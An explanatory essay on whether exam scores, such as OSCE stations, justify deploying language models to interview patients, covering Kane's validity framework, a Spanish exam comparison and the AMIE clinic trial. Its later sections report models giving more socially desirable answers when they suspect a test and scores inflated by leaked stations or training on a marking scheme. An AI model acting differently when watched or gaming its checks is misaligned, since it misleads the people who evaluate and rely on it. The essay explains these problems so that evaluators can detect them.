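Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 new stations, including altered cases and follow-up questions, and a hospital is considering letting it interview patients before their appointments. The hospital wants to know how the model will behave with those patients, which nobody has observed yet. Getting from the 90 passes to a decision takes several steps of reasoning, and any of them can fail.

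### Kane's chain of inference

In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), the testing specialist Michael Kane proposed writing this reasoning out as an argument and then checking whether it is plausible. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide for medical educators, describes four steps in the later version of his framework. The table applies these steps to the hospital.

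| Step | What the hospital assumes |
|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks are a fair record of what the model did at each station |
| Generalisation | The model would do about as well at other stations from the same blueprint |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well with real patients |
| Implications | Using it would therefore be a good decision |

Strong evidence for one step can't make up for weak evidence at another. Kane advises testers to concentrate on the most doubtful assumptions, and complains that they tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get. For example, running one station a thousand times gives a precise pass rate for that station but doesn't address more doubtful assumptions.

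Rodriguez, Sánchez-Ismayel and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Implementation of an Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, used the framework to plan a five-station surgery examination for 28 students in Venezuela. They supported the scoring with checklists and examiner training, and generalisation with a blueprint. For extrapolation, they relied on the case writers' opinion that the cases resembled real clinical problems. They set the pass mark at 54.8 per cent, based on six teachers' estimates of what a barely competent student would score.

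The middle steps of this chain are weak. The researchers measured how well checklist items agreed within each station, but not how well marks agreed across stations, and they did not compare the marks with the students' later work on the wards. This may be good enough for a small course examination, but a hospital that relied on the same evidence for an AI model would be assuming that the two most doubtful steps hold.

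Broader conclusions need more evidence, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out in applying Kane's approach to machine learning. "This model can take a history from a cooperative patient who types in English" is much easier to support than "this model understands medicine". Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) states that evidence for an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify a use of the score, because the use may have bad consequences. The model might interview patients very well and still be a poor choice if half of them could not use the software.

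None of the four steps is about understanding. Dai, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Kane's argument-based validity framework*, consider the four-step version limited and look to language testing for improvements. Language testers often add a step called explanation, which attributes the scores to an underlying ability. A claim that a model passed because it understands the medicine belongs at this step.

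### Equal scores, different abilities

For people, the explanation step rests on long experience. The University of Sydney (2026) gives the example of a student who does well in the bar exam. We can reasonably expect her to make a competent lawyer, because people who learn enough law to pass can usually apply it at work. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, so the same mark may mean something different for a model.

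García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) looked for such a difference in Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. These exams are multiple-choice, not OSCEs, but people had just taken them, so the researchers could compare human and model results question by question. They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with a neutral prompt and with one that told the model to act as an expert. Each of these 12 configurations answered the 839 questions once.

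The best configuration got 94.8 per cent right. The researchers tested whether the same questions were hard for people and models by comparing the share of people who answered each question correctly with the share of configurations that did. The correlation was 0.40.

High scores alone would lower this correlation. For 81 per cent of the compared questions, all 12 configurations answered correctly, so it is impossible to tell which of these the models found harder. The researchers therefore simulated models that differed from people only in being better by a uniform amount on a single scale of ability. The simulated models gave a correlation of 0.63, with a range of 0.59 to 0.66. The correlation for the real models was well below this, so they differed from people in more than overall ability.

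Suppose a student and a model each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. The student misses ten questions about rare diseases, but her examiners can safely assume that she would recognise an ordinary chest infection, because almost everyone who reaches her level can. The model gets all the rare diseases right and misses ten questions about common problems. Despite its equal score, it might do much worse than the student in a general practice, where most patients have such problems.

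The Spanish study also tested some simple shortcuts. A program that used only surface features of the questions scored 34.4 per cent, about the same as always choosing the longest option. These cues can't explain scores above 90 per cent, though subtler shortcuts might still contribute.

The models did worse on questions with images. Their odds of answering correctly were about a third of those for other questions when they saw the image, and about a ninth when the researchers withheld it. For a model that got 95 per cent of the other questions right, this would mean getting about 86 per cent right with the image and 68 per cent without it. A model that can answer two thirds of the image questions without seeing the images must be getting a lot from the text. A correct answer to an image question is therefore weak evidence that the model can read an X-ray, although the text may contain good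 medical reasons for the answer.

The study tested 12 configurations from only two companies and ran each one once, so some of the errors may have been due to chance. The simulation assumed that the models' advantage was the same everywhere, so a model with a better memory but otherwise human abilities would also have failed to match the simulation. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón conclude that model scores are not equivalent evidence of human competence, but they do not conclude that the models are incompetent.

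### The dispute over human tests

Two position papers disagree about whether researchers should test AI the way they test people. One of them, *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025), has a subtitle that begins "Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests". It compares the practice to strapping a heart monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of 0 that the robot is dead.

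Their statistical argument starts from a simple model of how a person's ability affects the answer to question i:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The mark on question i can be modelled as Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ, where ξ is the ability that the test should measure, αᵢ is the question's starting level, λᵢ is how much the mark rises with ability, and εᵢ is the part due to chance and everything else. Test developers estimate α and λ from the answers of many people. The test has measurement invariance if a person and a model with the same ability would have the same chances of getting each mark. Without measurement invariance, equal marks do not imply equal ability.

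Suppose most students have to reason to answer a question about drug interactions, so their marks rise steeply with understanding and λ is 0.8. If nearly every language model can recall the answer from a table in its training text, λ for models may be only 0.1. A right answer is then very weak evidence that a model understands, though it would be strong evidence that a student does.

Sühr and colleagues illustrate the danger with personality tests. These often include opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I am usually quiet", and reverse the score for one of them. A model that strongly agrees with both gets 5 for the first and 1 for the second. Its average of 3 is close to the human average, but only because it agrees with everything. Likewise, a candidate that asks every question on a checklist can get a good student's mark without thinking like a good student.

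High reliability does not show that a score measures understanding. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dorner and others in which models' answers to a personality test were consistent with one another but did not group into the five traits that the test measures in people. An OSCE could similarly rank models consistently by something other than clinical understanding, such as how thoroughly they follow instructions.

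In the opposing paper, "Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans", Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) want AI researchers to adopt the statistical methods of human testing. Benchmarks usually give every question equal weight, even one that is badly written or has the wrong answer in the key. People who design tests for humans would notice that strong candidates get such a question wrong more often than weak ones, and remove it.

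The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhuang and colleagues accept that different questions are difficult for models and for people, so they would estimate each question's difficulty from models' answers. Sühr and colleagues object mainly to using values estimated from people, and they too want to borrow from the science of testing. The Spanish results support that objection but don't count against Zhuang and colleagues' proposal.

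The main disagreement is whether AI models form a population that can be measured. Zhuang and colleagues think models behave similarly because they share a basic design and much of their training text. Sühr and colleagues doubt it. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were versions of the same few. New models may also behave differently from those used to calibrate the test, which is a serious practical problem for any pass mark based on earlier models.

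A hospital can avoid part of the dispute about understanding by claiming only that a model asks the right questions, which it can support by watching the model question enough varied patients. To claim that the model has a doctor's understanding because it got a doctor's mark, the hospital would have to meet the much stronger requirement of measurement invariance, which means that the exam measures the same thing in models as in people. The hospital has to observe more of the model's behaviour directly when it can infer less from general experience with people.

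### Failures that do not look human

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) identifies two mistakes that can lead examiners to conclude that a model understands nothing when it fails in a way no student would. They may overlook other causes of the failure, or they may assume that the model lacks an ability because its method differs from people's.

As an example of the first mistake, they describe an experiment on sentences with several nested clauses. People did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better, so the original comparison had measured preparation as well as grammatical ability.

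Too little computation can also hide a model's ability. One experimental model could refine its calculations for a chosen number of steps before answering. It had to complete a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few steps, the model gave a higher probability to "jars" than to "glow sticks", but with more steps it gave the higher probability to "glow sticks", the right answer. An examiner who allowed only a few steps would have underestimated what the model could do.

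Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the second mistake with addition. A model that had learned a general method could add, even if no person would use that method, whereas a model that had memorised a huge table of sums could not, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. The low correlation in the Spanish study is not by itself evidence against understanding, because the models may understand medicine in a way that makes different questions hard for them than for people.

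Critics can also measure machines against an inflated idea of human ability, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation." Irrelevant details can sway doctors too, so a model's mistake is informative only if competent doctors rarely make it.

These warnings do not excuse every failure. Anyone who blames the format for a failure should change it and see whether the model improves, as the researchers did with the nested sentences. A difficulty that has nothing to do with understanding may still matter to the hospital. If a model needs five minutes to reason well but the clinic's software allows it only ten seconds, patients will get poorly reasoned answers.

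### From the examination to the clinic

Extrapolation from an examination to practice is hard to check even when the examinees are doctors, because someone has to observe them at work without changing how they behave. Rethans and colleagues did this with 36 general practitioners in the Netherlands (*Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, 1991). The doctors handled the same simulated cases in an examination and in their own surgeries, where the simulated patients arrived unannounced among the real ones.

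The doctors did more of what the marking standards required when they knew they were being examined. Their total examination scores were a very weak guide to who would do well in the surgery, though the two were more closely related once the researchers accounted for efficiency and the length of the consultation. A doctor with a full waiting room may skip questions for good reasons. Rethans and colleagues concluded that poor performance at work does not necessarily show a lack of competence. The greater worry for the hospital is that a candidate who can do something may not do it on an ordinary day.

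*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (Tamblyn et al., 2007) provides better evidence for extrapolation. The study followed 3,424 doctors who took Canada's national clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, about 17 per cent had received at least one complaint that regulators considered justified. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower for communication received about 38 per cent more of these complaints.

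That is a modest effect for a large difference in scores, and most patients who receive poor care never complain. But it shows that a few hours with simulated patients can reveal something about the next ten years of a doctor's career. Nobody has shown a similar link for language models, which stay in use for far less than ten years.

The closest evidence comes from AMIE, the Google system that had done well with actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes its use with 100 real patients at a large clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Each patient had a typed conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinic sent the transcript to the doctor or nurse practitioner who would see the patient.

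Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors used the medical records to establish the final diagnoses for the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE had listed the final diagnosis first in 56 per cent of cases, among its first three in 75 per cent and among its first seven in 90 per cent. Evaluators who did not know the source of each plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's staff in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of the plans. They rated the staff's plans as more practical and cost-effective.

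AMIE beat doctors on nearly every measure in its first simulated examination, but this advantage had largely disappeared in the comparison with staff seeing real patients. AMIE did not necessarily do worse with real patients, because the staff could speak to patients, examine them and read their records, and often had AMIE's transcript as well. The doctors in the simulations could only type. The loss of AMIE's advantage supports the objection that typing had held those doctors back.

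The accuracy figures may also be too high. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it depended on clinical judgement. But many clinicians had read AMIE's suggestions before making that judgement. Clinicians were surveyed about 44 appointments for which they had read the transcript, and in 57 per cent of these they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. If AMIE's suggestions influenced the final diagnoses, they would have matched more often, raising its measured accuracy. AMIE's accuracy tended to be lower for the 46 patients whose diagnoses a test had confirmed, though the difference was not statistically significant.

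Real patients gave AMIE lower ratings than the actors had in earlier studies, and fewer than half thought it seemed honest or would keep their information confidential. Actors have no medical secrets at stake, which may explain why the earlier studies did not show this. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect a basic limitation of simulated examinations for systems that talk to patients.

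The study still falls short of ordinary practice, the top of Miller's pyramid. It excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, mental health problems and people who had only a phone. A doctor watched every conversation through a shared screen, and the patients knew it. No doctor had to stop any of the 100 conversations, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, add that the study had no control group, so the results cannot show whether AMIE improved anyone's care.

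### When the candidate suspects a test

The doctors in the Dutch study knew when they were taking an examination but not when a patient was an actor. A language model has to work out from the text whether it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a recent model often considered that it might be in a test.

There is evidence that models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, though they need not. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* describes a 2024 study in which models gave more socially desirable answers to personality questions as the growing number of questions made it clearer that this was a test. The shift was as large as 1.2 standard deviations and was greater in more capable models. Nobody seems to have measured whether models also take better medical histories when they suspect they are being examined.

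A hospital could test whether a model does better in an open examination than in ordinary use by copying Rethans's method. During a supervised trial, it could mix simulated patients with the real ones and give the model the same cases in an open examination. If the model did much better in the examination, the hospital should rely on the unannounced results. This would cost far less than sending actors to surgeries, but the simulated patients would have to be convincing. A model may detect that a patient is simulated if the patient is tidy and cooperative and mentions each symptom in a complete sentence.

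### Preparing for the examination

Examinations change how candidates prepare, sometimes for the better. Most of the Venezuelan students and all their examiners agreed that the OSCE had changed how students studied, and they reported more emphasis on clinical skills. But Rodriguez and colleagues warn that students often learn what they need to pass and neglect the aims of the course. The makers of AI models have the same incentive to focus on passing, and they can train a model on thousands of practice stations far faster than a student could work through them.

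Stations that have leaked into a model's training text inflate its score. Suppose a model would pass 70 per cent of new stations, but 20 of the 100 in the examination have leaked, and it passes all of those. It will pass about 56 of the other 80, so its score will be about 76 per cent. If half the stations have leaked, its score will be about 85 per cent. Adding more stations from the same collection will reduce the random error in the score but not the inflation.

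Zhuang and colleagues suggest looking for leaks with a standard formula for the chance of a right answer:

P = c + (1 − c) × σ[α(θ − β)]

θ is the candidate's ability and β the question's difficulty. α is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The guessing parameter, c, is the chance that somebody with no relevant knowledge gets the answer right, usually about 0.25 with four options. If σ is 0.1 for a weak candidate, P is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1, or about 33 per cent. If many weak models have seen the question, c might appear to be 0.8, and P rises to 82 per cent. A very hard question that weak models keep getting right has probably leaked.

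Another warning sign is a candidate who answers hard questions correctly but misses easy ones. With models, however, the examiner must not use students' results to decide which questions are hard. Difficulty for people correlates only moderately with difficulty for models, so a model that had never seen the questions could easily show the same pattern.

Zhuang and colleagues also recommend adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each question for a model based on its previous answers. Each model then sees only part of the collection, so less of it leaks. In one experiment they cite, 50 well-chosen questions produced almost the same ranking of systems as nearly 1,000 did. But the method saves time by skipping easy questions, on the assumption that a model that handles difficult ones would handle those too. An examiner looking for imitation should still ask the easy questions, because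 an imitator may fail some of them.

Training on the marking scheme is harder to detect, because a model can be trained this way without seeing any of the stations. If a judge gives marks for asking about allergies and expressing sympathy, the model learns to do both with every patient. Some of this change in behaviour may help patients, but the examiner has to find out how much of the gain in score depends on these particular cases and this judge.

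Stations written after training and kept secret remove the advantage of being familiar with the cases. Held-out examiners are people or model judges whose marks and instructions the developer has never used in training. Using them removes much of the advantage of knowing how the examiner marks. The invented results below compare a model before and after training.

| Examination | Before | After | Gain |
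|---|---|---|---|
| Practice stations, practice judge | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Fresh stations, practice judge | 58% | 80% | 22 points |
| Practice stations, held-out examiners | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| Fresh stations, held-out examiners | 52% | 62% | 10 points |

The best estimate of the general improvement is 10 points, a third of what the developer would see. The earlier version's lower scores in the last row show that the fresh stations were a little harder and the held-out examiners a little stricter. An examiner who tested only the trained model might mistake the effect of these differences for an effect of preparation, so testing the earlier version as well is essential.

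Even the 10 points may not reflect better understanding, since a routine such as asking about allergies earns marks at new stations too, and different examiners often reward the same things. The held-out examiners should therefore ask their own follow-up questions and use altered cases, like the version of Gurmeet's case in which a decongestant explains his symptoms. If the model now asks every patient about medicines but still diagnoses the tumour after hearing about the decongestant, it has learned to ask the question without understanding how the answer affects the diagnosis.

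New stations also quickly lose their value as tests. Many models run on their developer's computers, so the developer may keep a copy of every conversation. The examiner has to either get an agreement that forbids this or treat each station as public once a model has taken it.

A pass also applies only to the version that was examined. After 50 conversations in the Boston clinic, AMIE had become so slow that the researchers replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, and may well have been right. But a hospital may find that its software now runs a model nobody has examined, a problem it would not have with a doctor who had passed. The hospital would have to repeat at least some of the examination, with new cases, whenever the model or its instructions changed.
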